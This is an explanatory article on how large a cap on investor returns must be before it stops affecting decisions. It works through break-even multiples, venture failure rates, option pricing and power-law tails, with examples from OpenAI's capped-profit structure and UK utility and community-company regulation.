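# How large a cap on investor returns must be before it stops affecting decisions

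## What is a return cap, and when does it bind?

A return cap is any rule that limits what investors may receive from a firm, however much the firm earns. Ordinary shareholders are entitled to everything left after a company has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes. A return cap limits their claim to a stated amount, and any money beyond it goes to someone else, such as the firm's customers, a charity or the public. Governments have used caps to keep monopolies from overcharging. Some founders have chosen caps so that they could raise money without promising investors all the gains from a very large success.

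Caps vary widely in how tight they are. Regulators of electricity, gas and water networks often limit the owners' yearly return to close to the least that investors would accept. British law limits the dividends of community interest companies, which exist to benefit a community rather than their owners. US health insurers must spend a minimum share of premiums on care or refund the shortfall, which limits their profit. The AI developer OpenAI (2019) capped the returns of its first round of investors at 100 times their money. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes what may be the loosest cap, an advance pledge by AI firms to give away a rising share of extremely large profits.

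A cap of 100 times the investment can affect investors' decisions even though hardly any investment returns that much. People who back risky ventures are often paying for the small chance of an enormous success, and the cap limits how much they would receive from one.

### How a cap divides the money

Let X be what investors would receive without a cap, and C the cap. With the cap they receive min(X, C), the smaller of the two. The rest goes to the residual claimant, meaning whoever receives the money left after the firm has paid every capped claim. For an investment of $1 million under a cap of 100 times, the division looks like this (in millions of dollars):

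| Return without a cap, X | Investors receive min(X, 100) | Residual claimant receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 400 | 100 | 400 − 100 = 300 |

The investors gain from every extra dollar the firm makes up to $100 million, as ordinary shareholders do. Past that point, they have no financial reason to care whether it makes $101 million or $400 million.

A cap works only if it covers every way money can leave the firm. The British government's *Community Interest Companies Guidance* describes limits on several of them. Dividends to private shareholders may take no more than 35% of profits. The company may buy back shares only at or below their paid-up value, and if it closes, shareholders get back their capital and any unpaid dividend but no share of the growth. Interest on loans is capped at 20% if it depends on the company's performance. Without these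 additional rules, an investor could use a buyback or a loan to collect what the dividend limit rules out.

A multiple cap limits investors' returns to a multiple of the money they invested, as OpenAI's did. A rate cap, the usual form for utilities, limits returns to a yearly percentage of invested capital. A multiple cap becomes stricter in yearly terms the longer investors wait to be paid. An investor who collects 100 times the original stake after ten years has earned about 58% a year, but if the same payment takes twenty years, the yearly return is about 26%. Under a rate cap, the total allowed grows with time if unpaid returns compound. A cap of 10% a year then allows only 2.6 times the investment after ten years but passes 100 times in the forty-ninth.

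In the remaining form, investors give up only a share of returns above a threshold. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, is setting up such a scheme for long-duration electricity storage, which includes reservoirs filled by pumping water uphill when power is cheap. Ofgem's *Draft guidance on the Special Licence Conditions* (2026) provides for a minimum and a maximum yearly revenue, with the operator paying over part of anything above the maximum. If investors in the table's last row could keep 30% of the excess, they would receive 100 + 0.30 × 300 = $190 million. The windfall clause also has this form, with brackets like those of an income tax.

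Ofgem first proposed that operators keep 10% of revenue above the cap. Respondents to its consultation objected that so small a share would discourage risk-taking and distort decisions about when to run the plant. Ofgem's *Financial Framework* (2025) raised the share to 30% to strengthen operating incentives. Storage developers stood to gain from a higher share, so their complaints are not neutral evidence, but their reasoning is standard. Sharing rules and outright maximum returns both weaken a firm's incentive to contain costs, according to *Price Cap Excessive Returns*, an entry in the Regulation Body of Knowledge, an online reference on utility regulation. A manager has less to gain from saving a pound if the owners keep only 10p of it.

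### Pricing delay and risk

Calculating what a cap costs an investor requires comparing a certain payment today with an uncertain payment years away. Present value accounts for the delay. It is the sum that would grow into the later payment if invested today at a given yearly return. At 10% a year, $100 million due in ten years has a present value of $100 million ÷ 1.10¹⁰, or about $38.6 million.

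The yearly return in that calculation should be the cost of capital, which is the return investors need to invest in a venture of a given risk. Nobody can observe it directly. For its storage scheme, Ofgem started with a risk-free return of 2.26% above inflation and a stock-market return of 6.75%, and assumed that a storage project's returns move 1.125 times as strongly as the market's. This gave 2.26 + 1.125 × (6.75 − 2.26) = 7.31% a year, which Ofgem then used to calculate the cap. Respondents thought the 1.125 was too low, partly because it relied on comparisons with National Grid, a regulated network company with safer revenues. Ofgem kept the 1.125 as an indicative figure but raised the market return to 6.9%. Investors may therefore think a cap is below the cost of capital even when the regulator considers the two equal.

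Expected value accounts for risk. It is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability, so a 5% chance of $100 million, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 = $5 million. If the payment is also ten years away, the $100 million is worth $38.6 million today, and the expected value today is 0.05 × 38.6 = $1.9 million. The same calculation in reverse gives the break-even multiple, which is the payoff on success, per unit invested, that exactly compensates investors for the delay and the chance of failure.

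### Reached is not the same as binding

A cap on returns binds when it changes someone's decision. This often doesn't coincide with returns actually reaching the cap.

Suppose an investor can put $1 million into one of two projects, with all figures in present value. The modest project has a 50% chance of returning $6 million, and the ambitious one has a 10% chance of returning $50 million. Each returns nothing if it fails. Without a cap, an investor who goes by expected value picks the ambitious project, because its expected return is 0.10 × $50 million = $5 million, compared with 0.50 × $6 million = $3 million for the modest one.

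Under a $20 million cap, the ambitious project is worth only 0.10 × $20 million = $2 million to the investor, who now picks the modest one. The modest project can return at most $6 million, so the cap never reduces an actual payment, even though it changed which project the firm built.

If the cap is raised to $40 million, the ambitious project is worth $4 million to the investor. That is still more than the modest one, so the investor picks it, just as they would with no cap. If the project succeeds, the investor loses $10 million to the cap, even though the cap did not affect the choice.

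The accounts show whether returns reached a cap, but it is harder to tell whether the cap was binding, because that depends on what people would have done without it.

Economists face the same problem with price controls, which limit what a firm may charge rather than what its investors may take. A classroom infographic from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta defines a price floor as nonbinding when it has no effect on the market price, and places such a floor at or below the price at which supply meets demand. But a control in the nonbinding position can still affect the price. Salant, Shobe and Uler (2018), in conference slides, credit Dwight Lee with showing in 1973 that, without uncertainty, a price ceiling that will hold at any later date already affects today's price. The University of Virginia's Cooper Center describes a model and laboratory experiments with price floors for goods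 that people can store, such as emissions permits. Introducing a floor strictly below the going price could make that price jump. The experiments only partly supported the model, because a soft floor did not raise the price as predicted.

In electricity markets, a price cap can reduce investment even when prices are below it most of the year. Some power plants run only in the few hours a year when demand is near its peak, and they must earn back their construction cost in those hours. In a numerical example in *Capacity Payments in Imperfect Electricity Markets* (Joskow 2007), the price can rise to $4,000 per megawatt-hour during shortages. If the price is capped at $500, investors build less capacity, and the system has nearly 200 hours of rolling blackouts a year, ten times as many as with efficient investment. Those hours are about 2% of the year, and prices are below the cap the rest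 of the time.

In the same paper, Joskow calls a cap "binding" when prices reach it, and he reports that the price caps in US markets were "rarely binding constraints". He concludes that the caps were unlikely to be the only reason for too little investment. Rarity alone doesn't justify that conclusion, as his own example shows. Better support comes from his observations that prices stayed below the caps even during most hours of shortage, when the caps should have mattered, and that emergency measures by grid operators were holding prices down.

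### Whose decisions?

So far, one investor has made every choice. In a real firm, investors decide whether to put money in, managers decide how to run the business, employees decide whether to join and how hard to work, and whoever controls the firm decides which projects go ahead. The same cap may bind some of these people but not others.

Some rules treat particular groups differently. The 35% limit on a community interest company's dividends does not apply to dividends paid to a charity, so two holders of similar shares can face different terms. OpenAI capped its employees' returns as well as its investors', and negotiated the level separately with each partner. Since 2014, the European Union has limited bankers' bonuses to 100% of base salary (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2025). That rule raises similar questions about effort and risk, but it is not a return cap in the sense used here because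 it limits staff pay, not shareholders' returns.

A cap can also affect investors and managers at different times. An investor makes the main decision at the outset and may have little left to decide afterwards, while a manager makes choices every day. A cap that seemed remote when the investor signed can weaken cost control years later, once profits approach it. A cap can also deter investors from the start. In 2014 the British regulator of community interest companies acknowledged complaints that the asset lock, the rule reserving a company's assets for its community, was deterring investment. Muckle LLP's *CIC Regulator favours reform of dividend and interest caps* (2014) reports that the regulator favoured abolishing a separate limit on the dividend per share, then 20% of the share's paid-up value. The complaints do not measure how much investment was lost, and neither do dividend records,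 because they exclude people who never invested.

The effect of a cap may depend most on who makes the decisions. In the example of the two projects and the $20 million cap, a foundation might both choose the project and receive everything above the cap. It would get nothing from the modest project and would expect 0.10 × (50 − 20) = $3 million from the ambitious one, so it would pick the ambitious project, as an uncapped investor would. The investors would prefer the modest project, but they would still invest because they expect $2 million for their $1 million. The cap therefore changes which project is chosen only when the investors choose. OpenAI's nonprofit held both of the foundation's roles under the 2019 arrangement, although its stated purpose was to pursue a mission, not to maximize its payout.

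### Three ranges

In the version of the example where the investor chooses the project, the decision changes as the cap rises from zero. Below $2 million, the investor doesn't invest, because even the modest project, with its 50% chance of success, is worth less than the $1 million it costs. From $2 million to $30 million, the investor funds the modest project. Above $30 million, the ambitious project is again worth more than the modest project's $3 million, so the investor chooses it, as they would without a cap. The cap therefore stops affecting the decision at $30 million, even though it can still limit the investor's return until it reaches $50 million.

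*The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a university teaching note, describes the same three ranges in the theory of utility regulation. If the allowed return, the rate of return a regulator lets a utility earn on its capital, is below the cost of capital, the utility cannot finance itself. If it is somewhat higher, the utility can operate but chooses a wasteful mix of capital and labour. If it is as high as an unregulated monopolist would earn anyway, the utility behaves like one and keeps its costs at a minimum. Laboratory experiments on price controls, described by the Cooper Center, provide evidence for the last range, since a price floor low enough that theory predicted no effect had none.

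The boundaries depend on who chooses the project and on the form of the cap. When the foundation chooses, investors know they are backing the ambitious project and will refuse any cap below $10 million, because at that level their expected return (0.10 × $10 million) only just equals their stake. Above $10 million, the foundation picks the same project as an uncapped investor would, so the middle range disappears. When the investor chooses, keeping a share of the returns above the cap lowers the upper boundary. With a 10% share, the cap stops affecting the choice at about $27.8 million rather than $30 million. With 30%, the share Ofgem settled on, it stops at about $21.4 million.

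## How high must a cap be for investors to put money in at all?

An investor who cares only about money will accept a cap if the payments it allows, discounted for delay and the chance of failure, are worth at least the stake. When the foundation chose the project, the lowest cap such an investor would accept was $10 million on a stake of $1 million, with both figures in present value. Including the delay explicitly turns this test into a formula for any venture.

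### The break-even multiple

Suppose an investor puts in $1. With probability p the venture succeeds and pays M dollars after T years, and otherwise it pays nothing. If the cost of capital is r a year, the expected payoff in present value is pM / (1 + r)^T. Setting this equal to the $1 stake and solving for M gives the break-even multiple:

M = (1 + r)^T / p

The numerator compensates for waiting, and dividing by p compensates for the chance of failure. At 15% a year, $1 has to grow to 1.15¹⁰ = $4.05 over ten years. If the investment has a 5% chance of success, a success must pay 4.05 / 0.05 = 81 times the stake.

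The formula also gives the lowest chance of success at which investors will accept a given cap. Over ten years at 15% a year, a 100-times cap is enough if the chance of success is at least 4.05 / 100 = 4%. A 7-times cap requires a chance of at least 4.05 / 7 = 58%, which rules out any venture more likely to fail than to succeed.

These figures assume that success pays investors the full cap, but it may pay less. If a venture has a 5% chance of success and would then pay 30 times the investment, investors will refuse it with or without a cap, because they need 81 times. A cap deters investors only if it is below the break-even multiple and success would otherwise have paid at least that multiple.

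### Choosing the cost of capital

A cost of capital of 15% is close to what US venture funds have recently earned. *US Private Equity & Venture Capital Benchmark Commentary* (Sample, Carneal and Slotsky, 2026) covers 2,816 funds formed between 1981 and 2024. Over the ten years to the end of 2025, the funds' pooled return after fees was 14.9% a year, while the same cash put into the S&P 500 share index on the same dates would have earned 15.0%. The funds returned 15.5% a year over 15 years, 12.9% over 20 and 8.1% over 25, compared with 14.2%, 11.3% and 9.9% for the index.

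Past returns show what investors received, which may differ from what they required. These returns are after fees, so a fund must earn more than 15% on its companies for its investors to receive 15%. If the required return is 20% a year, a ten-year venture under a 100-times cap needs a 6.2% chance of success, compared with 2.6% if the required return is 10%.

Venture capitalists often ask for more when they judge a single deal, commonly around 30% a year. Using 30% as r would raise the required chance of success to about 14%, but that probably counts failure twice, because investors who set a hurdle this high usually mean the return a deal should earn if it goes well. Over ten years, 30% a year compounds to 13.8 times the stake, which is also the break-even multiple for a venture with a 15% cost of capital and a 29% chance of success.

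Fund results support this reading of the hurdle. In Carta's *VC Fund Performance* (2026), which groups funds by the year they started, a yearly return of 15.5% was enough to rank in the top quarter of every group from 2017 to 2024. Most of these funds have yet to sell all their companies, so the figures may change, but investors who expected an average of 30% would have been disappointed by almost all of them.

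### How delay tightens a fixed cap

The table shows what two multiple caps allow as the wait gets longer, again at a 15% cost of capital.

| Wait | Yearly return at 100 times | Chance of success needed | Yearly return at 7 times | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 151% | 2% | 48% | 29% |
| 10 years | 58% | 4% | 21% | 58% |
| 15 years | 36% | 8% | 14% | over 100% |
| 20 years | 26% | 16% | 10% | over 100% |

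The required chance of success doubles about every five years, because money earning 15% a year doubles in that time. After about 14 years, a 7-times cap is too low even for a venture that is certain to succeed. A 100-times cap reaches that point after 33 years.

Investors rarely know in advance how long they will wait to be paid. This uncertainty helps them slightly, because an early payment gains more in present value than an equally late one loses. If a venture with a 5% chance of success is equally likely to pay after five years or fifteen, its break-even multiple is about 65, compared with 81 if it pays after exactly ten. A delay that investors did not expect when they agreed to the cap hurts them, because the multiple stays the same while its present value falls.

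### Caps that grow each year

A firm can offset the effect of delay by letting the cap rise. If the cap starts at K times the stake and grows by g a year, investors can receive up to K(1 + g)^T times their stake after T years. With a cost of capital of r, the present value of that cap is K × ((1 + g) / (1 + r))^T times the stake. If g equals r, the present value stays at K times the stake however long investors wait, and if g is higher, it rises with time.

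According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, the press reported in 2023 that OpenAI's cap would grow by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap that starts at 100 times the stake would reach 619 times after ten years and 3,834 times after twenty. Discounted at 15% a year, those amounts are worth 153 and 234 times the stake, while a fixed 100-times cap is worth 25 and 6. Over ten years, the chance of success an investor needs falls from 4% with the fixed cap to about 0.7% with the growing one.

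A growing cap is also much harder to reach. An investment growing by 30% a year reaches a fixed 100-times cap in about 18 years. The same investment would take more than 57 years to reach a cap that starts at 100 times and grows by 20% a year, and an investment growing by 20% or less would never reach it. If returns reach the cap, investors who discount at 15% gain by leaving their money in, as long as the firm keeps growing at least as fast as the cap.

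A compounding cap on the rate of return is a cap on the multiple investors can receive, starting at 1 and growing each year. If it grows at exactly the cost of capital, investors break even only when the venture cannot fail. A venture with a 10% chance of paying after ten years would need a rate cap of about 45% a year, because its break-even multiple is 40.

### How often venture investments fail

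Venture investors used to say that a third of their investments lost money, a third roughly broke even and a third did well. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) compared this rule with data from the investment firm Correlation Ventures on more than 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013. Of these, 65% returned less than the money invested. About 4% returned more than ten times the investment, according to *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven't Changed Much* (Levine, 2019). When the firm reran the data for the decade before the 2019 post, which partly overlaps the first period, almost two thirds still lost money and fewer than 4% returned ten times or more.

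Losses were less common in a later count, which Correlation Ventures published in a July 2023 *VC by the Numbers* post. It covered companies that had been sold, gone public or closed over the previous decade. Nearly half the financings lost money, as did 37% of the dollars invested. Investors who use 50% as the failure rate are therefore relying partly on data from 2020 and 2021, when losses were unusually rare.

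Choosing startups carefully may not improve these odds. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) compared each investor's portfolio of startups founded between 2010 and 2022 with random portfolios matched by year, industry, region and number of deals. The real portfolios were no more likely than the random ones to contain very high multiples.

They measured success by the size of a startup's next funding round relative to its current one, counting it as zero if no round followed within three years. This is a rough substitute for investors' returns, since a profitable company may not need another round. Still, the finding gives investors a reason to start from the average failure rate when they estimate p.

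### Partial successes

The 2004–2013 figures imply that about 31% of financings returned between one and ten times, and those payments help cover the losses. If we ignored them and counted a financing as a success only when it returned more than ten times, p would be 4% and the ten-year break-even multiple would be 101. A 100-times cap would then be just too low for the average venture investment.

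To include them, subtract their expected value before dividing by p. If a venture has a probability q of paying a smaller multiple m at the same date, the formula becomes:

M = ((1 + r)^T − qm) / p

If the 31% pay back three times the stake on average, the break-even multiple falls from 101 to (4.05 − 0.93) / 0.04 = 78. If these smaller payments come after five years and the investor can earn 15% a year on them until year ten, the multiple falls further, to 54.

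Money recovered from failures matters much less. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) reports data on 1,808 investments made through AngelList, an online investing platform. The investments that returned less than the stake lost 81% of it on average. If 65% of investments recover 19% each, the break-even multiple drops by only about 3.

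### Dilution and staged investment

When a firm sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller fraction of it. After this dilution, an investor whose break-even multiple was 81 still needs $81 per dollar invested, but the firm must grow more to pay it. If the firm sells 20% of itself in each of three later rounds, an early investor keeps 0.8³ = 51% of the original share. The firm must then become worth about 158 times its original valuation to pay 81 times the investment, and about 195 times to reach a 100-times cap. Dilution makes the cap harder to reach, but it can also make the investment unattractive regardless of the cap.

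Most venture investors also commit money in stages, so they can stop if the firm does badly. For example, a ten-year venture might have a 4% chance of success. The investor puts in 25 cents now and another 75 cents in year three, but only if the firm passes a test. The firm has a 20% chance of passing and, if it passes, a 20% chance of success. To break even, the first 25 cents must still return 101 times the amount invested if the firm succeeds. The later 75 cents must return only 1.15⁷ / 0.20 = 13 times, because it is invested for seven years at better odds. The break-even multiple on the whole dollar is about 35.

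Staging therefore lowers the cap an investor needs on the total, though someone who joins only the first round still needs a cap of 101. An investor with the right to join the second round on terms better than break-even could accept a lower cap in the first.

The chance of getting from one round to the next can change quickly. Sourcery's *Carta's VC Fund Performance Report*, a newsletter summary, reports that 52.1% of companies that raised a Series A (usually the first large round) in 2020 reached Series B within three years, compared with 21.5% of those that raised one in 2022. If the odds at later stages stayed the same, a fall that large would make the first round's break-even multiple 2.4 times as high. However, the 2022 companies may have been slower to raise money, and some may still succeed.

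### Are high caps "commensurate with the risks"?

OpenAI described its 100-times cap as "commensurate with the risks in front of us". At a 15% cost of capital and a ten-year wait, that cap would be just high enough to justify investing in a venture with a 4% chance of paying the full 100 times. A chance that low was plausible in 2019. OpenAI was focusing on new technology rather than commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe artificial general intelligence.

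But the description fits many caps equally well, because OpenAI did not publish the odds or the wait it assumed. If the chance of success was 20%, investors needed only 20 times their money, and a 20% chance of the full 100 times would have been worth almost five times their stake in present value. If half the successes would pay 100 times and the other half only 10, the average success would pay 55 times, and investors would need a 7.4% chance of success instead of 4%.

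Ordinary venture investments offer a rough comparison. According to a16z's *Performance Data and the Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital*, investments that returned more than ten times the original money averaged about 20 times in good funds and almost 70 times in great ones. The day after OpenAI's announcement, the machine-learning researcher Irpan wrote in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* that a 100-times return falls between what an early investor would make on a very good startup and on an extraordinary one. Investors in successful funds have therefore done well with winners that returned less than 100 times on average. OpenAI would need a cap that high only if it were riskier or slower to produce returns than a typical startup.

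OpenAI also expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds as it made progress, which is consistent with the formula. If the chance of success rises from 5% to 40% and the remaining wait falls from ten years to six, the break-even multiple falls from 81 to about 6. Correlation Ventures found the same pattern in actual returns. Series A investments lost money about 6 percentage points more often than Series B investments, but on average they returned more, by a little over 0.7 times the amount invested. These averages include both successes and failures, so they can't show how high a cap on one successful firm should be.

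### Bargaining and rival investments

In practice, investors and founders negotiate and don't have to use this formula. An investor with a strong position can demand far more than the break-even multiple. But negotiating a lower share price can't make up for a cap that is too low. A larger ownership share lets the investor reach the cap sooner or in more outcomes, without raising the most they can receive per dollar invested. An investor who needs 81 times their money will refuse a cap of 50 times, even if the firm offers them all its shares.

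The parties can negotiate the cap both before and after the investment. Irpan recorded critics' worry that OpenAI's cap might rise from 100 times to 1,000. An investor who expects an increase can accept a lower cap at the start. For example, a fixed cap of 60 times is too low for an investor who needs 81, but an even chance that the firm will double it raises the expected cap to 90.

Rival investments without caps can raise the multiple investors need, but only when investors have limited money and can find unusually good deals. Otherwise, adding the rivals to the calculation would count them twice, because the cost of capital already reflects what investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. If money is limited and the next-best deal is worth $1.50 in present value for every dollar invested, the capped venture must be worth as much. The required multiple in the 5% example then rises from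 81 to 121, and investors would turn down a 100-times cap that they would otherwise accept.

Such bargains should be rare when money is plentiful, because competing investors push up share prices. AI companies took 65.4% of US venture deal value in 2025, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026), so investors who disliked a cap had many alternatives, though expensive ones. PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025) puts the median valuation of AI companies in late rounds at about three times that of other companies. A capped share could therefore still be the better investment if its price was low enough.

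*OpenAI Guarantees 17.5% Minimum Returns to Private Market Investors* (Inabinet, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that OpenAI offered private equity firms a minimum return of 17.5% a year as it tried to outbid Anthropic for investors. A guarantee reduces the multiple investors need because it covers the outcomes in which they would otherwise lose money. If OpenAI were certain to keep the promise, the minimum return would pay about five times the stake over ten years, more than the 4.05 times that a 15% cost of capital requires.

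Some investors want more than a financial return. When several technology companies were reportedly considering investing in OpenAI, Fortune (2024) judged that some mainly wanted to stay close to the company and secure access to its technology. If that access is worth 30 cents per dollar invested, the financial payoff has to cover only the other 70 cents. In the 5% example, such an investor would accept a cap of 57 times the investment, while a purely financial investor would need 81 times.

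## How much value does a very high cap take away?

The break-even multiple is based on a single payoff for success. A real stake might return 3 times the investment or 300 times, and a cap removes only the part of a return that exceeds it. The value it removes depends on how likely returns are to exceed the cap and how far above it they could go.

### A capped stake is a stake minus a call option

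If a stake would pay investors X without a cap, then under a cap C it pays min(X, C), which equals X − max(X − C, 0). The subtracted term is the payoff of a call option, which gives its holder whatever an asset is worth above a set price, called the strike. A capped stake therefore equals an uncapped stake minus a call option with its strike at the cap. Whoever receives the returns above the cap holds that option, as OpenAI's nonprofit did under the 2019 arrangement.

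A call option is worth more when the asset is more volatile, because the holder gains from large rises in the asset's value but loses nothing more once that value falls below the strike. A 100-times cap therefore takes almost no value from a stake in a steady business but a great deal from a stake in a very risky one, even if the two stakes would sell for the same price without the cap.

### What the Black-Scholes formula gives

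Traders commonly price options with the Black-Scholes formula, which has five inputs. For a stake worth $1 today under a 100-times cap, they are:

- S = 1, the value today of the stake without a cap.
- K = 100, the strike, which is the cap.
- T = 10, the number of years until the payoff.
- r = 0.04, the interest rate on safe loans, which converts the strike into today's money: 100 × e^(−0.04 × 10) = $67.03.
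- σ, the volatility, which is the standard deviation of the stake's yearly return, measured with continuous compounding.

The value of the option is:

Call = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T), d₂ = d₁ − σ√T, and N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below d.

Pricing the option doesn't require an estimate of the return that investors expect from the firm. A trader could copy the option's payoff by holding a changing number of shares, bought partly with borrowed money, so the option should cost the same as the copy. The share price already reflects any optimism about the firm.

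At 60% volatility, d₁ is −1.268 and d₂ is −3.165. The option is worth 0.1025 − 67.03 × 0.000775 = $0.05, so the cap reduces the stake's value by about 5%. The table shows the results for other volatilities.

| Volatility | Chance of ending above the cap | Share of value above the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.004% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.08% | 5% |
| 80% | 0.17% | 23% |
| 100% | 0.18% | 48% |

The chances in the table are based on the formula's assumption that the stake grows on average at the safe interest rate, so they are too low if investors expect faster growth. They also don't measure how much value the cap takes away. Between 80% and 100% volatility, the chance of passing the cap barely changes, but the value above it doubles. This is because returns that pass the cap exceed it by an average of about 400 times the stake at 100% volatility, compared with 200 times at 80%.

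A longer wait increases the loss, as higher volatility does, because the stake's value has more time to move. At 60% volatility, a cap of 100 times the stake takes away 5% of the stake's value over ten years and 34% over twenty. Raising the cap removes a larger fraction of the loss when volatility is low. A cap of 1,000 times cuts the ten-year loss from 5% to 0.3% at 60% volatility, but only from 48% to 23% at 100% volatility. At 100% volatility, the cap would have to be more than 150,000 times the stake to bring the ten-year loss below 1%.

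Investors can make up for such a loss by paying less per share, because most outcomes here fall below the cap and a larger stake pays more in all of them. That didn't work in the all-or-nothing venture, where success already paid the full cap. At 100% volatility, each dollar invested would have to buy shares that would be worth about $2.40 without the cap.

### Why a private AI firm strains the formula

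Black-Scholes assumes that prices move smoothly, that volatility is constant and known, and that anyone can trade the shares at any moment without cost. It also assumes that returns are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Shares in a private company can't be traded at any moment or without cost, so nobody can keep adjusting a holding to copy the option's payoff, and nothing forces the option's price to match the formula.

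The volatility is also uncertain. Cochrane estimated the standard deviation of venture returns at 107%, down from 3,282% before he corrected for the fact that investors mostly see prices for companies that do well. The formula needs the volatility of compounded returns, which is lower. If returns are lognormal, there are two reasonable ways to calculate it from his results. His standard deviation and average simple return of 59% imply a volatility of about 61%, while his average simple return and average compounded return of 15% imply 79%. A 100-times cap takes about 6% of the stake's value at the lower volatility and 22% at the higher one.

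Cochrane also found that investments in later rounds were steadily less risky. A volatility taken from a firm's earliest years and applied to all ten would therefore overstate the value the cap takes away, while one taken from a mature company would understate it.

Private valuations change mostly when a company raises money, is sold or closes. Othman (2026), in *Is Venture Capital Intrinsically Cyclical?*, studied almost 1,500 seed investments (the earliest outside money a startup usually raises) made through AngelList between 2015 and 2017. The portfolio's reported volatility was 9.3% a year, but rose to 30.7% when he statistically removed the tendency of good months to follow good months. Investors can't use the portfolio's volatility to price a cap that applies to each company separately, because one startup's gains offset another's losses in the portfolio. Using 30.7% would make a 100-times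 cap appear to cost practically nothing.

Prices can jump even when a company's shares begin to trade publicly. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares at $83 in its November 2026 stock-market debut and that trading opened at $111.50. The company's valuation briefly passed $2 trillion that day but ended it at $1.27 trillion. Part of the opening jump may reflect a low offer price rather than news about the company. Someone trying to copy an option on the shares could not have traded at prices between $83 and $111.50 during the jump, although the shares later fell back into that range and closed at $97.17.

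### If returns follow a power law

The assumption that matters most for a very high cap is the lognormal one, because it determines how quickly the largest returns become unlikely. Many investors think venture returns follow a power law instead. Under a power law with minimum k and tail exponent a, the probability of a return above x is:

P(X > x) = (k/x)^a

If a is 1, returns above 200 times are half as likely as returns above 100 times, and returns above 2,000 times are half as likely as returns above 1,000 times. Under a lognormal distribution, each further doubling cuts the probability by a larger fraction than the last.

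Reaction Wheel's *Power Laws in Venture* (2015) gives a simple model of how a power law could arise. If companies grow at a constant rate g and investors have the same chance of selling each year, selling after i years on average, the tail exponent is 1/(g × i). With continuous growth of 26% a year and an average wait of four years, the exponent is 1/(0.26 × 4) = 0.96. Faster growth or longer waits lower the exponent and put more value in rare, huge outcomes. The model is crude because real companies grow more slowly as they get larger.

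The share of value above a cap follows from the probability formula. If a is greater than 1, the average return is ak/(a − 1). The average amount above C is the sum of P(X > x) over all x beyond C, which comes to k^a × C^(1−a)/(a − 1). Dividing this by the average return gives:

Share above the cap = (1/a) × (C/k)^(1−a)

To find the cap that leaves only a share s above it, solve for C/k:

C/k = (1/(a × s))^(1/(a−1))

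| Tail exponent a | Share above the cap when C/k = 100 | C/k needed to lose under 10% | C/k needed to lose under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 5 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 44 | 4,400 |
| 1.3 | 19% | 900 | 1.9 million |
| 1.2 | 33% | 40,000 | 4 billion |
| 1.1 | 57% | 4 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ |

The cap in the formula is a multiple of k, the smallest return on the power-law part of the distribution, and k may differ from the amount invested. Suppose a venture has a 5% chance of success, and returns after a success follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5. For investors to break even without a cap, successes must return 81 times the stake on average, so k must be 27. A cap of 100 times the stake is then only 3.7 times k, and 35% of the value lies above it. If every investment followed the power law from 1 times the stake upwards, the same cap would remove 6.7% of the value. The same cap therefore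 removes a larger share of the value from ventures that rarely succeed.

As a approaches 1, the exponent in (C/k)^(1−a) approaches zero, so the share above any fixed cap approaches 100%. The St. Petersburg game illustrates why. A player has a one-half chance of winning $2, a one-quarter chance of $4, a one-eighth chance of $8 and so on. offsquare's *On Power Laws* describes this as a power law with an exponent of 1. Each of the infinitely many possible prizes adds $1 to the expected value. If the most a player can win is $100, the game is worth only $7.56. Raising the maximum to $1 million increases that to about $21, and the expected value above the cap is still infinite.

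No real investment has an infinite expected value, because there is only so much money in the world. This limit reduces the share of expected value that a cap removes, especially when the exponent is low. Suppose no investment can return more than 10,000 times k. With an exponent of 1.2, the share removed by a cap of 100 times k falls from 33% to 23%. With an exponent of 1, it falls from 100% to 45%. The result then depends heavily on the largest return that investors consider possible, which they can't learn from ordinary deals.

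### How heavy is the tail of venture returns?

Studies report power-law exponents in two ways. The tail exponent, a, describes the probability of exceeding a given return. Many papers instead report the density exponent, often written α, which describes the probability of returns very close to a given value and is exactly 1 larger than a. A density exponent of 2.3 therefore means a tail exponent of 1.3, with 19% of value above 100 times k. Mistakenly using 2.3 as a in the formula would give 0.1%.

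The estimate of 2.3 comes from *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (Othman, 2020). Othman studied 1,808 investments in companies that had not reached their third large funding round (Series C), using valuations as of June 2019. He fitted the power law to the investments that had made money, 1% of which had returned at least 22 times the amount invested. A lognormal distribution matched the smaller returns but predicted too few above about 10 times, and it implied that the best return, over 100 times, was virtually impossible. Many of the gains were only on paper, and he left out companies whose valuation had never changed.

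Cochrane, by contrast, found that a lognormal distribution described venture returns well. Both findings could be right about most investments, since the two distributions are hard to tell apart until returns get very large. But a 100-times cap lies in the range where they differ, and few investments return that much.

The financings from 2004 to 2013 that Correlation Ventures studied allow a rough check of Othman's tail exponent. According to Levine, about 10% returned at least five times the money invested, and 4% returned at least ten times. Collaborative Fund's *Tails, You Win* puts the share that returned at least 50 times at half a percent, or about 100 companies. The fall from 10% to 4% implies an exponent of 1.32, and the fall from 4% to 0.5% implies 1.29, although the second figure is sensitive to rounding. Both are close to Othman's. If the pattern continued, about one financing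 in 500 would return more than 100 times the money invested.

Another check comes from Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in venture funds. *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns* (Koh and Othman, 2020) cites the firm's record of more than 7,000 investments from 1985 to 2014. The 6% that returned at least ten times the money invested produced 60% of total returns. If all the returns followed a power law and the investments were of equal size, the tail exponent would be about 1.2.

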